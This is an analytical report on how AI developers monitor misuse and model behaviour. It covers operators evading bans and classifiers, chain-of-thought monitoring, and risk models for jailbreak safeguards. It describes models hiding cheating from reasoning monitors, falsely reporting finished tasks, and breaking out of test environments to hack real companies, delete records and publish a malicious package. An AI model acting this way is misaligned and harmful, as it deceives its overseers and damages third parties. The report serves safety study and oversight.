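One case began in May 2026, when a biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread and evade immunity. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the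 platform from new subscriptions under new identities and had changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models.

Other operators had prepared for bans. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news.

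Bans are even less useful when attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use Claude at a customer's expense. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Blocking a stolen key would cut off an innocent customer, while the hacker switched to another key.

A ban can also come after the model has given most of its help. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the group, its members had built their own simulation tools that worked without Claude.

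The results look better for propaganda, because Anthropic can often see an operation while its operators are still planning it. Most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine attention, and in several cases it closed the accounts before the operation had built an audience. But fake news sites often fail to find readers anyway, so Anthropic's actions cannot explain all of the low attention. The operations with the widest reach used established state media, which could keep broadcasting without Claude.

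### Biological research in the 2026 report

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its services for biological weapons. Its five cases all involve working scientists, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm. It banned at least three of the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, which is much easier to establish than involvement in a weapons programme. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

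The frameworks' thresholds mostly concern people with little training, and none of the five cases involves such a person. The classifiers may have deterred novices, very few novices may be trying, or the monitoring may have missed them. The published cases are consistent with all three explanations.

One case suggests that a safeguard limited the help someone received. A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says this was because classifiers on its stronger models would have blocked the work, and it estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. That would be a benefit, even though nobody stopped the research at the time. But Anthropic doesn't describe the researcher trying to use a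 stronger model, so he or she may have chosen the weaker ones for another reason, such as price.

In two other cases, scientists redesigned toxins with little interference from the classifiers, which Anthropic had built to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concludes that no classifier can reliably tell a drug developer from a weapons developer in such work, and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

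### Privacy and stored conversations

This kind of monitoring requires a company to keep conversations and sometimes read them. People discuss illnesses, legal trouble and trade secrets with chatbots, and stored records can leak or end up in court. Staged review reduces the number of harmless conversations that people read. In the example above, using two monitors instead of one cuts that number from 10,000 to about 10, although software still scans all 10 million conversations.

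Investigators may also see information about people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Those requests contained sensitive information, and the customers thought they were talking to Kimi.

The chikungunya platform hid what its users were asking by using a service with a contract under which the AI provider stores nothing, and they continued to reach Claude this way after the bans. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to insist on such contracts, but Anthropic now argues that to offer advanced biology capabilities safely, providers need to retain some data and check users and their institutions. The argument is convincing for the small group of people who use advanced biology capabilities.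 It would not justify storing everyone's conversations for longer, because most people never ask for anything that would help a weapons programme.

### What companies would have to publish

Anthropic says that its published cases are its most notable ones, not typical misuse. They show that monitoring finds and interrupts some operations, but a reader cannot calculate from them what share it finds. A rise in the number of bans would not settle the matter either, since it could mean better detection or more crime. To make a detection rate known, companies would need to publish at least these figures:

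- the share of traffic that each monitor covers, and how much it misses because of contracts or mistakes
- the number of flags at each stage of review, and how many of them investigators confirm
- the number of realistic test cases that the company or outside testers plant in the traffic, and how many the monitors catch
- the time from the first harmful request to the flag, and from the flag to the ban
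- the number of banned operators whom the company later recognises under new accounts

Planted cases are necessary because reading a random sample would be impractical. In the example above, about 2 harmful conversations remain undetected among nearly 10 million, so a reviewer would have to read about 5 million to expect to find one.

Outside tips offer another way to estimate the share of misuse operations that a company detects. Suppose that a company's own monitoring finds 60 operations in a year, and that outside investigators independently find 20, including 12 that the company had already found. If the outsiders' cases are representative, the company detected about 60% of all operations and missed about 40. This estimate would probably be too high, because careless offenders are easier for everyone to find. It would still be more informative than a list of selected cases, and a company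 that records how each investigation began already has much of the data.

Even if a company knew what share of misuse it detected, it could not tell from that whether harm had fallen, because it loses sight of offenders when they leave its service. For example, Anthropic closed the accounts of the North Korean hackers before they could send a prompt, but their campaign continued, and outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims. There might have been more if the hackers had been able to use Claude, but nobody knows how many.

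## Monitoring the models' own behaviour: reasoning traces, outside reviews and incidents

The frameworks also cover harm that no user intends. An AI agent may cheat on its task, deceive the person it works for or break into a computer it wasn't asked to use. Closing a user's account doesn't help in these cases, so the developer has to monitor the model itself, including copies used inside the company.

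### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another model can read this text and flag signs of planned misconduct, such as a remark about faking a test result. The company can then block the action or ask a person to review it.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from rival AI companies, universities, non-profits and the UK's AISI made the case for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that a model has to think in writing on hard tasks. Today's language models produce text one small piece at a time, passing information through a fixed number of layers for each piece. A result from the last layers can get back to the first ones only as written text. A task with many consecutive steps therefore forces the model to write down intermediate results,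 much as a person does in long division. People can usually read these notes because the model learned to write from human language.

Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks without needing to, but a monitor can rely on this much less than on reasoning that a task requires. Even on a hard task, a model may write out harmless-looking reasoning and leave the incriminating part unwritten. Some dangerous actions may also need very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring written reasoning alongside other safeguards, and warned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

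A month later, OpenAI published figures from real use alongside GPT-5. It ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of its traffic to find answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. Its older model o3, for instance, had sometimes falsely claimed to have finished tasks. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

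At those error rates, the monitor would flag 21 of every 1,000 gpt-5-thinking responses. About 17 of those would be deceptive, and the monitor would miss about three other deceptive responses. But false alarms make up a larger share of flags when deception is rarer, and OpenAI did not say how common deception was in its internal set. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because the same monitor checked both. Some flagged cases were minor, such as failing to cite sources when there were none to cite.

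### How training can spoil the evidence

A company that can detect bad reasoning will be tempted to train it away. If it penalises a model whenever a monitor flags a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training rewards both equally, because the penalty depends on what the model writes, not on what it does. If the flags then disappear, the company can't tell which has happened, because it can no longer rely on the monitor to reveal cheating.

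Experiments in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) support this. They build on a 2025 finding that putting such a monitor into the reward can produce hidden cheating. When only the random starting point varied, some training runs ended with little cheating and others with almost constant cheating, but the monitor's score was equally low in both.

Reasoning can become less useful for monitoring even when training doesn't penalise it. Korbak and colleagues feared that models might drift away from readable language as companies trained them more heavily on results alone, or that new designs might let models reason without words. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on badly specified rewards cheated on at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of two other kinds of task. Monitors missed most of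 this because the models either claimed in their reasoning to be following the instructions or wrote only a few uninformative phrases. A stronger monitor improved detection scores by only about a tenth of the scale.

The July statement called on developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning remains, publish the results and consider them in training and release decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) made much the same request on behalf of the industry. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a method that needs few resources, in which a model grades whether the reasoning is legible and whether it covers what a reader would need. The paper advises against using these scores as a training target, for the reason given above. The scores also don't account for a model that strategically hides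 its reasoning.

OpenAI added its own measurements to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026, more than eight months after the release. Monitors given the model's reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and final answers. The reasoning of gpt-5-thinking was also easier to monitor than o3's, which makes the fall in flagged deception more credible. If the model had merely stopped writing about its deceptions, it should have become harder to monitor.

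### Two rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal tests for misaligned behaviour on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI (2025) described the exchange as the first of its kind.

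According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and the Claude 4 models, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, so the public got some of the missing information from the exchange.

A competitor is a useful tester because it has no reason to overlook faults and may test for problems the developer never thought of. But the models were already on the market, so the results could not affect their release. The testers also used simulated situations, and Anthropic ran its tests with some of the outer safeguards switched off. The results therefore show how the models tended to behave in those settings more than how the finished products would.

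### The pilot sabotage report

Two months later, Anthropic published an argument that its own models were unlikely to sabotage anything important. Anthropic (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk of misaligned actions leading to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a document. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for a future model that would need one.

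The argument rests on three claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when instructed to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The claims reinforce one another, because a saboteur that often blunders and writes down what it is doing would probably give itself away before it did much damage. In one test, Anthropic gave Opus 4 an ordinary task together with a secret harmful one, and the model could not avoid mentioning the secret task in its reasoning. Anthropic also monitored most of its staff's use of Claude Code after the fact and reviewed code before adding it to shared projects. It considered none of these measures strong by itself.

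Anthropic then examined nine routes by which the model could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, stealing its own weights and distorting decisions inside a government. The three claims are more reassuring about long operations than about single acts. Anthropic was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm its developer, but this route was also the furthest from a catastrophe.

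In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was low, but had three significant reservations. METR thought a model might learn not to write about misaligned goals without having to plan the concealment. It thought Anthropic had been too confident that Opus 4's recognition of tests did not distort the results. It also could not see how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, which depends on the precautions in place. These reservations did not change METR's conclusion, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

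The review's most valuable result was a correction to Anthropic's account of its own training. METR asked how much that training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible, then investigated and found that it might not have been. The company blamed internal miscommunication, revised parts of the report and changed its practice for newer models. Without METR's question, Anthropic would have published a safety argument based on the mistaken account.

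The change did not last. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had again found models being trained on their reasoning because of configuration errors. In April 2026, this and other faults led the company to freeze changes to its main training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as opportunities to cheat. A company can intend not to train on reasoning and still do so by mistake, so outsiders need some way to check.

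Anthropic's redactions were modest. They covered how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ from each other and how its internal research was going. METR read both versions and judged that, on balance, commercial interests and the risk of misuse justified the cuts. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut. The only removed details that mattered to METR's judgement were the growth in computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic added a partial description of these at METR's suggestion.

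METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. It had no direct way to verify the computing figures. Anthropic could read the review before publication to protect confidential information, and made no changes.

These reviews became regular in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first regular risk report under its new policy did not adequately support its claims about automated research, but accepted Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence.

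METR also tried a joint review of several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that any participant could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and that companies could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned those cuts only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. This was still an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some of its reports to companies for approval.

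### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated at OpenAI for six days without payment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the test would be scored. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so investigators could not treat them as proof of what the agents had done.

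Anthropic then searched its own records. It started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, had found three incidents by the next day, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. It found a fourth in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed and that it discovered while assembling material for METR. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which a model reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found no further case of similar severity.

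All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks.

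| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Entered an outside machine, gained administrator rights and read someone's personal information | It used up its computing allowance, having tried eight times to give up an impossible task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the target's, took user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
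| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. It withdrew that view in September. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly.

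The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed the responses from the real internet one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly stated that the system was real in about 1% of its steps. Adding more signs that the system was real made the model mention the possibility more often but did not make it less likely to continue. An explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

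The misleading instructions still contributed to the attack. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the attack as authorised because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed the episode with an explicit prohibition, the model stopped completely. Anthropic now tells outside testers to write instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims about the environment that may be false.

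Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). AISI also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. METR (2026) found no evidence of such attacks in an initial scan of its own tests.

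### Tests as a source of risk

Tests of dangerous abilities are hazardous because testers take a model that is not yet well understood, remove its safeguards and tell it to attack something, thousands of times. If the task is impossible, the model may look for a solution outside the exercise. The tests are still necessary, but they need containment as strong as that of any other powerful system. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of containment, the configuration of the environment.

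Anthropic's internal monitoring also had a gap in its coverage of tests. The company monitored its staff's coding agents, but for most tests it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to end them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

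Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape or to use an unexpected internet connection. The classifier also ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and extended offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is off limits and monitor each run live. These measures are also relevant to the European Commission's inquiries.

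Anthropic also checked which of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three, but testers turn these off for hacking exercises because the instructions themselves trigger them. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Anthropic built them after the incidents, with such behaviour in mind.

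The most troubling result came from the monitor that reads reasoning, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, and this led the monitor to treat it as simulated too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, the reasoning helped, and the monitor would probably have caught the attack only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. Since reading the reasoning can make a monitor better or worse, a company would do well to run one monitor with it and another without.

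The incidents also brought to light a decision Anthropic had made in training Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with some early exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, a difference within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In later simulations modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

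### When a model recognises a test

Tests of a model's conduct assume that it would behave the same way in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic found explicit signs of recognition in about 5% of the conversations its automated auditor held with Opus 4, and saw little change in the model's behaviour when they appeared. That figure counts only the cases the model put into words, and METR objected that recognising a test may be simple enough to do without writing anything. While METR was finishing its review, Anthropic saw stronger warning signs in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

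In the break-ins, models made the opposite error and treated the real internet as part of a test. Anthropic thinks its training may encourage this, since many training tasks take place in simulations. In its reconstruction of the incidents, every run in which a model did something severely harmful also contained a statement that correctly identified the systems or the people as fake. Test results can therefore be wrong in either direction, and researchers can't correct for the error without knowing which. A model may look safer than it is if it behaves well because someone is judging it, or more dangerous than it is if it acts recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake.

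The problem most weakens claims that a model has no dangerous tendencies, because those claims depend on the model not misbehaving in situations it may have recognised as artificial. It affects tests of ability only if a model deliberately does badly, and Anthropic found little sign of that in Opus 4. It hardly affects tests that attack a classifier guard, because they measure whether a separate model blocks a given text.

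Records of real use can partly make up for this. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But a company can collect such a record only after release, and it has to look for incidents to find them. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems in January, before METR wrote its review, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

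## Risk models and substitution: from a stronger safeguard to less harm

A red team can measure how long it takes to break a safeguard, and a trial can measure how much a model helps a novice. To work out from either result how much harm is reduced, an analyst also has to estimate how many people attempt an attack, how long they persist and what they could use instead of the model. Risk models combine these estimates. Those published since 2025 range from a written argument with one rough number to simulations that calculate expected deaths.

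### Anthropic's argument for ASL-3

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it did not think anyone could confidently quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons, so its argument that the new safeguards were sufficient is mostly qualitative. It argued that attackers who need help for weeks or months would keep losing access, because universal jailbreaks that leave the answers detailed and accurate would rarely be public.

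The only number is Anthropic's rough estimate that such jailbreaks would be public on at most 10–20% of days. In support, Anthropic cited its red-team results and argued that most people who enjoy jailbreaking have little reason to attack the classifiers, because they block few subjects. It had also found that training a classifier against one kind of jailbreak can protect against quite different kinds. Anthropic did not calculate the number from these reasons, so it is best read as a forecast.

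A public jailbreak was the route that worried Anthropic most, but it considered six others.

| Route to sustained help | Why Anthropic thought it unlikely to work |
|---|---|
| Attackers find their own jailbreak | They would have to find it well before bounty hunters and hobbyists did |
| They buy a private jailbreak | The seller would have to keep it from everyone who might report it, and the purchase could expose the buyer |
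| They misuse an exempt customer's access | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked credentials |
| They steal the model's weights | The ASL-3 security standard makes theft very hard for most attackers |
| Someone else steals the weights and shares them | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would probably notice a widely available copy and get it shut down |
| They ask harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | The classifiers are designed to block this too |

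All seven routes lead to Anthropic's own model, so they omit attackers who give up on Claude and use something else. Anthropic could leave this case out because it defined harm as whatever its models add to the tools people had in 2023. By that definition, a safeguard succeeds if it withholds Claude's help, even if the attacker then gets the same help from another company.

The availability forecast has held up well so far. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had learned of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its contractors had also found none for sale in private forums, though it conceded that they might not have got into the right forums. However, the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers reported took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. It did not say how long. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, one of its ways to notice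 jailbreaks in real use, because the results were not actionable enough, so the absence of known public jailbreaks is slightly less reassuring.

Meanwhile, exempt customers can now give more people access without the classifiers than before. By February, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time.

The contractor gap is hard to reconcile with the forecast. In 2025 Anthropic said it would treat any failure of its output classifiers as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through the unfiltered platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. For them, every day was a bad day for eleven months, compared with one day in five in the forecast. In February Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons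 "very low but not negligible". In August it changed that February rating to "low", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### A safety case that ends in a number

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to make this kind of argument quantitative in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Three of the six researchers work at the UK's AISI. The paper's example is a hypothetical developer that wants to show its model, with safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm each year.

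The developer first has red-teamers work through a list of harmful requests and records how many each red-teamer gets answered over time. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their score instead of banning the account, which would interrupt the test. A separate team determines how much time to add for each ban by trying to get around the company's identity checks.

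Experts then estimate four things: the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), an attacker's chance of success after spending time *t* on the project (*p*(*t*)), and how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend (*w*(*t*)). The annual risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. A safeguard lowers this average by making the same progress take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 60 days with an unguarded model to reach a 10% chance of success, and getting past the safeguard adds 90 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 60 days but only 5% would persist for 150, the safeguard stops seven-eighths of the attackers who would otherwise have reached that 10% chance.

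This helps in interpreting the red-team hours. Seven hours of work add little to a project that takes months, unless a novice would need many times as long as the expert or would have to start again after every fix.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still had to carry out their projects. So a developer that always corrects a problem within a month would be fast enough. Anthropic's 2025 report set a similar limit of 30 days for acting on a significant change in its assumptions. The delay would be useless against an attack that needs only a few days of help, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open. They call their risk formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having none.

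Another problem is that substitution can let a safety case succeed even if the safeguards don't work. The developer has to show how much risk its model adds, which is the risk with the model deployed minus the risk without it. If attackers can already download an unprotected model that is just as useful, the risk without the developer's model is high, and releasing another one adds almost no risk.

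Anthropic now addresses this by distinguishing marginal risk, the risk its models add to that from other developers, from absolute risk, the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. Its February rating covered both. Absolute risk is the more demanding test, because a company can't pass it by arguing that its rivals' models pose similar risks.

### Estimates of the risk itself

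The frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the harm it is likely to cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that such thresholds leave out the attackers, their targets and the path to harm. Their method, developed at SaferAI, multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts estimate these factors first without AI, then with models that have particular benchmark scores.

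*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI of the time increased the estimated risk. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind, and for the others the researchers used language models prompted to act as experts. For the kind that both estimated, the language models predicted less total risk than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

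Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. He considered a hypothetical AI that enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, this AI would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the annual chance with AI. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

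Only one of these efforts quantified the effect of safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and fell to 0.4% if a package of countermeasures was also in place. By these estimates, the package would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or 89%.

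This striking result applies to a whole package of measures, so it does not estimate the effect of one company's classifiers. The package required leading models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and it required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts therefore had to assume that the best substitutes did not exist.

The forecasters had also badly underestimated AI progress. Most had not expected a model to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. They do respond to evidence, however, and most slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, as the institute reports in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought that if a later trial found a fivefold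 improvement in the laboratory, the chance of an outbreak would only double.

### A simple model of a safeguard's effect

A few lines of arithmetic can show which of these uncertainties matter most. Let *s* be the share of attackers who can switch to an equally useful model without protection, *f* the share of the time that a jailbreak is available, and *q* the share of the model's ability that survives the jailbreak. Attackers who switch lose nothing. The others get *q* of the help for *f* of the time. If harm is proportional to the help attackers receive, the safeguard reduces it by

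(1 − *s*)(1 − *f* × *q*)

The upper end of Anthropic's forecast, one day in five, gives *f* = 0.2. The values of *s* and *q* are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for real attackers. The table uses *q* = 0.6, which is within the wide range found in tests of individual jailbreaks.

| | Nobody can switch (*s* = 0) | Half can switch (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak is available one day in five (*f* = 0.2) | 88% | 44% |
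| Attackers can wait for a jailbreak (*f* = 1) | 40% | 20% |

If Righetti's central estimate is right and an unprotected AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, the safeguard would leave about 1,400 of them in the best of these cases and 9,600 in the worst.

Whether attackers can wait for a jailbreak depends on how the days with one are distributed. If 73 such days came in a single block, an attacker would have no help for the rest of the year. If they were spread evenly, the longest wait would be four days, a small delay in a project that takes months. Attackers can also save up dozens of questions, ask them all in one day and keep the answers. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if attackers need advice at moments they cannot predict or postpone, or if they often miss new jailbreaks because each is hard to find and use.

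Account bans help because someone who keeps trying jailbreaks may be banned before the next one works. Automated red-teaming could help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's system, tested on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations. Anthropic reports that it needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. A company with such a tool can find and fix more flaws before anyone else finds them, but an attacker who built a similar one would not have to wait for a public jailbreak.

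The assumption that harm is proportional to help is the weakest part of the risk model. An attack may fail if any one step is wrong, in which case a 40% loss in the AI model's ability could prevent nearly all of the harm. If a single good plan is enough, the same loss might prevent very little.

Regardless of these details, even a perfect classifier cannot reduce harm by more than 50% when half of the attackers can switch to another model. Replacing the classifier in the table with a perfect one would therefore add only six percentage points to the reduction. Cutting the share of attackers who can switch from a half to a quarter raises the reduction from 44% to 66%. Once a company's safeguards are fairly good, the other models attackers could use affect harm more than further improvements to those safeguards.

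This also makes it hard to say how much any one company's safeguards reduce harm. If there were only two models, equally capable, and only one were protected, attackers would use the other and harm would not fall. If the second company then added the same protection, harm would fall by 88%, but that reduction would depend on both companies' safeguards.

### Where blocked attackers can go

Some substitutes are other companies' closed models. The chikungunya platform's operator sent biology questions to more permissive models after Anthropic banned his accounts, and FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 cheap to jailbreak. Those companies could still strengthen their safeguards or close an account, but nobody can do either for a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

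How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's estimate of four to eight months came from outside data on general ability. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the gap at less than a year and shrinking. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months (cited in *BioTIER*, 2026).

If the gap of four to eight months also held for biology, an open model as useful as Claude Opus 4 would have appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, though the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. So the share of attackers who can switch starts near zero, when only one or two companies have reached a given level of ability, and rises once an open model catches up. To switch, attackers also need the skill and the computers to run a large model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that some of the ten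 most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others, so most downloads are weak evidence of access to dangerous abilities.

Anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards. Developers have tried "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Developers also can't withdraw a model after releasing it openly. *Beyond the Binary* says open-weight models have "no undo button" and warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not show that they are safe.

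### Testing and filtering before the weights are public

Since a release is permanent, the developer has to find out beforehand what the model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and they used capture-the-flag exercises to train it in hacking.

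The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

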